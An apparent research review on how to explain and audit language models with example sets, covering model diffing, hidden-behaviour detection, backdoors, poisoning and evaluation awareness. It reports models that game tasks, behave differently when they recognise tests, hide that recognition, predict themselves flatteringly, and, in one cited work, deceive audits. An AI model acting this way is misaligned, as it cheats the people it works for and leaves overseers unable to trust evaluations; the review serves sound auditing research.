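*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) similarly reports that a language model found differences between two models about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described them in more abstract terms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* finds that when the change in behaviour is subtle, agents that compare two models do better than agents that examine only one. But when the researchers tested their agents on a model with a secret behaviour, the agents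 found real differences from the original model but not the secret behaviour. The researchers attribute this to how that model was made rather than to the agents.

Having two models helps the teacher choose examples, because the teacher can pick inputs on which the models' outputs differ. If the reader already knows how the original model behaves, the examples need to convey only the change.

### Using examples to change the weights

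Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use examples in another way. They take a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour and train the model on them, but allow only a small, randomly chosen fraction of its trainable weights to change. Their hypothesis is that a model that already has the behaviour somewhere will pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with the ratio

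R = (behaviour after training a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them).

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. None of the three had appeared on the researchers' own test prompts before training.

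The method also distinguished between the models in five pairs, where only one model in each pair had a hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had first tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour, with 100 responses each, but could not tell the models apart. So a behaviour that many prompts fail to provoke can still be detected from how quickly the model learns.

The investigator has to suspect a particular behaviour, because the training examples must demonstrate it or something closely related, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Training too small a fraction of the weights teaches the model nothing, while training too large a fraction teaches the behaviour to any model. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

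### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how it behaves would be much easier than testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' answers about their own behaviour with their measured behaviour, using nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including three leading models both with and without extended reasoning. Each evaluation divides its questions into groups and measures how often the model shows a particular behaviour in each group. For example, one evaluation groups questions by school and university subject and measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

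The researchers scored each source of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model shown the same record | 0.28 |
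| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Model's sampled behaviour in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model given only a description of the situation could predict almost nothing about its own behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the model did just as well when asked about AI agents in general instead of itself. Its answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

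The comparison most relevant to example sets is between two readers of the same record, Claude Sonnet 4 and the target model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the target model's behaviour better, so the useful information was evidently in the record and the target model had no privileged understanding of it. Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training two small models on about 24,000 claims about how prompt edits change the behaviour of one of them. That model did no better than the other, and the result was the same when the roles were reversed.

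However, behavioural evidence did not always beat self-report. Sampling the model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios gave an average correlation of 0.14. On an evaluation of whether AI agents act against the organisation they work for, it reached 0.56, compared with 0.19 for self-report. On the other evaluations, the generated scenarios were apparently too different from the real tests. Even accurate examples are of little use if the model behaves differently on the inputs the reader has to predict.

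The last row of the table is a demanding baseline that uses no information about the target model. On questions that measure ability, other models' results had a correlation of 0.83 with the target model's, mainly because the same subjects are hard for different models. On a test of whether agents follow a company's policy, the correlation was −0.09. An example set is most valuable for behaviour of this kind, where a reader needs evidence about the particular model.

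### Long searches and small example sets

The behavioural methods in all these studies used prompts that were generated or found by search, and nobody tried to find the smallest set that would rule out every alternative. CHIVE may collect 480 responses to explain one behaviour, with 30 to the original prompt and 30 to each of 15 edited versions. The AuditBench agent kept investigating until it had written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools returned. The success of such a search is weak evidence of how well a person would do with ten examples.

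A long search can still produce a short explanation. Four versions of the prompt are enough to illustrate the finding about Gemma's coding mistake. Two use parameter names that cause the error, and two use names that suppress it. With only one of each, the reader might think that only particular words, such as "max" and "min", matter. For the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, a teacher could show the same request for feedback from someone at Anthropic, a researcher at another company and a member of the public. Without the request from the other company's researcher, the reader might conclude that the model flatters all AI researchers.

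Countless other rules also fit these sets, so they are not teaching sets in the strict sense, and what readers infer from them still depends on their priors. The AuditBench results suggest that finding the inputs is often the harder part, since the same prompting techniques worked far better when a second model generated the inputs. A tool that reads the model's internals could help find inputs even if its output never appears in the explanation, as when the sparse autoencoder led the agent to ask about AI regulation.

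Researchers could compare the two kinds of explanation directly by giving some readers a small set of chosen examples and others the output of a tool that reads the model's internals, then asking both groups to predict the same model's outputs on new inputs. CHIVE comes closest to this, but its predictors without tools had only one transcript, which had not been chosen for its teaching value.

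## What a finite set of examples cannot establish

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 chemistry questions and records its answers. A program that stored those answers and returned nothing for any other question would produce the same record. So would a program that gave the same harmless answers to those questions but dangerous instructions in reply to all others. Nobody thinks that trained models work in either way, but that belief comes from what people know about training, because the record is consistent with both programs.

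Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the tester adds assumptions. The same is true in teaching theory, where two examples settle the bank's rule only for a reader who knows that it is a cut-off. Anyone who offers an example set as an explanation should therefore state the assumptions behind it, so that readers can dispute or test each one. For the bank, these might be that the model has a single cut-off, that scores are whole numbers and that the model treats test cases like real ones.

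### Rare triggers

Random testing needs no assumption about the kind of rule a model follows, but the test inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the model will meet in use. If the model fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that n random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

A tester who finds no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is good when n is above about 30.

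| Clean random tests | Failure rate is below | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.001% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

Ten randomly chosen examples, all with the expected output, can't rule out that a model fails on a quarter of its inputs. An upper bound on the failure rate also offers little protection against someone who knows a phrase that triggers the failure, because they can put it in every request they send, even if it occurs in only one ordinary request in a million.

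Hand-picked examples give no such bound, however many there are. The formula is based on how likely a random sample is to miss every failure, so it doesn't apply to inputs that a person chose. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses qualified applicants from one town, who make up 5% of all applicants. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 150 of them. Someone who picked 3,000 applicants from the city where the bank has its head office would find no errors, but the true failure rate would be 50 times the bound given by the formula.

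Hand-picked examples are better than random ones for checking a particular suspicion. If a tester suspects that a certain company's name changes a model's answers, a few requests that differ only in that name can confirm it, while thousands of random requests might never mention the company. This approach stops working when there are many possibilities and no reason to prefer one, as with the model that accepts none of 100 items. Casper and colleagues point out that access to a model's weights makes the search more efficient, because a program can calculate which small change to an input would most affect the output instead of trying changes blindly.

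### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a trigger that someone plants on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside firm to train a classifier. They prove that a dishonest firm can deliver a classifier that behaves normally, but whose output the firm can change for any input by using a secret key to alter that input slightly.

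Their first result holds for any model, provided the client can only run it. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who has collected altered inputs still can't make a new one, so a reader who saw a few of them in an example set would not learn how to activate the backdoor.

Their second result applies even if the client can read the weights and the training data. It covers two training methods, both for simple networks whose first layer is random. The firm follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

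Mechanistic inspection is therefore not a general solution. A tool that could detect every such backdoor from the weights would also solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, the second result does not show that a firm could hide a backdoor equally well in the weights of a large language model, and neither result concerns triggers that arise by accident.

Most research on backdoors in language models studies a more limited attacker, who can only add training examples with chosen outputs (*poisoning*). *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted this way cannot have cryptographic protection. The target model has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well. The attacker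 therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success at planting the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together when the key was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule a hard cryptographic problem.

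This helps anyone who wants to convey a trigger by example, but the defender must first have examples of the trigger. If the defender needs 500 and the trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a random search would have to check about 500 million inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. In practice, these examples come from deliberate attempts to break a model or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

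Some defences don't require anyone to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking that the firm trained the model honestly, including how it chose its random numbers. They also analyse a method that adds random noise to every input, which can destroy the slight alteration that activates the backdoor. But the client has to know roughly how large that alteration is, and a firm that knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

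### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Applicants have no reason to care whether the bank's model compares each score with 62 or looks it up in a table, as long as scores are whole numbers and nobody changes the model.

The difference matters when the inputs change or someone trains the model further. If the bank introduces half-points, a model that compares scores with a cut-off gives an answer for 62.5, but a model that uses a table has no entry for it. After further training on the new example (70, refuse), the first model may move its cut-off to 71 and refuse everyone below that, while the second may change only its entry for 70.

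Something similar happens with language models. Casper and colleagues describe how further training on a small number of examples can undo a model's training not to produce harmful content. A model that never learned the answer to a question and one that learned to withhold it could refuse in the same way, but only the second would be dangerous after a little more training. A tester who can only run a chatbot also can't examine the model separately from any filter on its outputs, which matters if someone later uses the model without the filter.

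In other cases, the inputs that would reveal the difference are hard to get. Suppose every X-ray with pneumonia in a collection comes from one hospital and every clear X-ray from another. A classifier that detects pneumonia and one that detects the hospital would agree on the whole collection, so no set of examples drawn from it could distinguish them. Someone inspecting a classifier's internals might find that it relies on a label in the corner of the image, but someone without that access could test for this by covering the label and running the classifier again. Behavioural evidence is insufficient only when nobody can find or make an input that reveals the difference.

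The best reply to this objection is that mechanistic inspection usually depends on a finite sample too. Activations change with the input, so tools that read them show only what happens on inputs someone has tried. The three attention heads in GPT-2 small passed their test on 2,048 pairs of prompts about giving things to people, and they might not have the same function in other kinds of sentence.

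Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, relied on even fewer prompts. They searched six open models for an internal signal that distinguishes test questions from ordinary conversation. They used 16 pairs of prompts to define the signal, then checked it on samples of 200 prompts. At the best layer of each model, the signal separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well. At several other layers, especially in the two Olmo models, it did worse than chance. The test questions came from benchmarks and the conversations from real users, so the signal might partly reflect differences in style or subject.

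Unlike a finite set of examples, a network's weights and design together determine its output for every possible input, so someone who fully understood them would not need to sample its behavior. Casper and colleagues see such understanding as a possible route to strong assurances, but they note that thorough explanations so far cover only simple tasks and that extending them to larger systems is an unsolved problem.

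### Models that recognise a test

The bank's model gives the same answer for a score of 62, no matter who enters it. A language model receives a whole conversation, which may contain signs that it comes from a tester. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them 746 transcripts and asking which kind each was. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Because the researchers asked the question directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

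Other reports measure how often models mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the share of tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs of a safety test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of runs on comparable real work.

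A model may register more than its output reveals. According to notes on *Evaluation Awareness*, an April 2026 report by Anthropic, in 6.5% of a model's turns its internal activations suggested that it suspected a test but its output did not. It voiced a suspicion in only 1.1% of turns. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests without saying so. In the open models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the internal signal predicted very poorly which answers would mention a test.

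The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced one of its choices. That figure, from November 2026, is the highest recent one for Anthropic's models, up from 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the report doesn't specify whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

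Models can behave better or worse when they take a task to be a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). In OpenAI's study, by contrast, all six models did worse on a test of whether they respected warnings than they did in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Runs in which the model worked out what was being tested succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real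 cases.

An example set collected under test conditions therefore describes how the model behaves under test, and a reader can't tell from the set whether it overstates or understates a behavior. At Fable 5.2's rates, a set of ten random runs would show no cheating about half the time if the runs included the line about a benchmark, but less than 2% of the time if they didn't. Example sets may be especially vulnerable to this problem because good teaching examples often look artificial. For instance, few ordinary users would send the same request three times while claiming to work for three different companies.

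The obvious remedy is to choose the examples from records of real use. Replaying old conversations is less reliable. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

Testers can also accept that a model will recognise tests and check whether this changes its behaviour. The two versions of peralice's prompt make this check possible, and readers who see runs from both learn something important about Fable 5.2. But the comparison only covers signs of testing that the experimenter thought to add or remove.

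Researchers with access to a model's internals can run another check. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, including cooperation with misuse, according to results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the company's report. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look better behaved than it is. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, suppressing those representations would remove a safeguard that also works in real use.

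Behavioural and internal evidence can both fail when a model is deceptive. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports instructions that enabled models to mislead both kinds of audit.

### The influence of whoever chooses

A set of examples can be misleading even if every example in it is accurate. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to one question in five. Ten examples chosen at random have about an 11% chance of all being right. A company that wants to advertise the model can run it on 50 questions and publish ten of the 40 or so right answers.

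Curators can also mislead themselves. An analyst who thinks the bank decides by salary might show five high earners who were approved and five low earners who were refused. If the bank actually decides by credit score, and scores tend to rise with salary, its rule could produce the same ten decisions. The set seems to strongly support the analyst's theory only because it leaves out high earners with low scores and low earners with high ones. Including at least one case where the analyst's theory and its nearest rival disagree would expose the mistake.

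Casper and colleagues raise both concerns about black-box evaluations in general. Results depend on how evaluators design their inputs, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust a model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. They add that a dishonest developer can exploit some black-box explanation methods to make harmful decisions look acceptable.

The most direct safeguard is to test whether a reader who has studied the example set can predict the model's outputs on a random sample of inputs that the curator has not seen. The 3/n rule applies to the reader's mistakes as it does to a model's failures. If 300 predictions are all correct, the reader probably disagrees with the model on fewer than 1% of such inputs. If 8 out of 100 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3.5% and 15%. The curator can choose the examples as selectively as they like, because the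 evidence comes from the random sample. The test still can't reveal rare triggers or provide evidence about inputs unlike those in the sample.

Li and colleagues used held-out data to check their selection of questions. They had 20 ways of asking whether a transcript came from a test, and for each model they looked for the best combination of up to five. There are 21,699 such combinations, so some were bound to look good by luck. They therefore chose each combination using 20% of the transcripts and measured the result on others. In a check with four models, the chosen combinations beat the average of 500 random ones at every combination size. A fixed set of questions that earlier work had selected for GPT-4.1 worked well for some models and poorly for others, much as examples chosen for one reader can fail with another.

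A simpler safeguard is to print a few randomly selected examples next to the chosen ones and label which are which. At the bank, the chosen pair (61, refuse) and (62, approve) shows where the cut-off is, and ten random applicants give an idea of how many people it affects. The random examples might also include something the curator hadn't expected. Ten are too few to show that a fault is rare, but they make a common fault harder to hide.

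Curators can also reduce their influence by fixing the selection rule before they run the model and by saying how many outputs they looked at. The number matters because ten good answers out of ten are much better evidence than the best ten out of 1,000.

### What auditors should be able to see

Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. They want auditors to have *white-box* access, which includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. They also want *outside-the-box* access to information such as the training data, the developer's methods and the results of internal tests.

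They illustrate what white-box access could add with an audit for flattery, which tests whether a model changes its answers to suit a user who mentions being conservative or liberal. With inputs and outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and report that none shows flattery. With access to the activations, the auditor could try to train a program to detect the user's politics from them. If no program could do this, the model would seem to have no internal record of the user's politics that it could act on. This would be stronger evidence than a collection of conversations without flattery, although the program would still be trained on a finite number of conversations. If a program succeeded, the auditor would know that the information was there, but not that the model used it.

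Developers worry that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's premises, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They also recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had, so others can judge its results.

The later experiments support part of this argument. In Anthropic's contest, the three teams that could search the training data all found the hidden objective, which supports outside-the-box access. The evidence for reading activations is weaker, since tools that read them did not improve predictions in CHIVE and helped with only some of the models in AuditBench. But auditors can also use the weights without interpreting them. They can train a model further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, or calculate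 which change to an input would most affect the output. Both methods produce new behaviour, some of which may belong in an example set.
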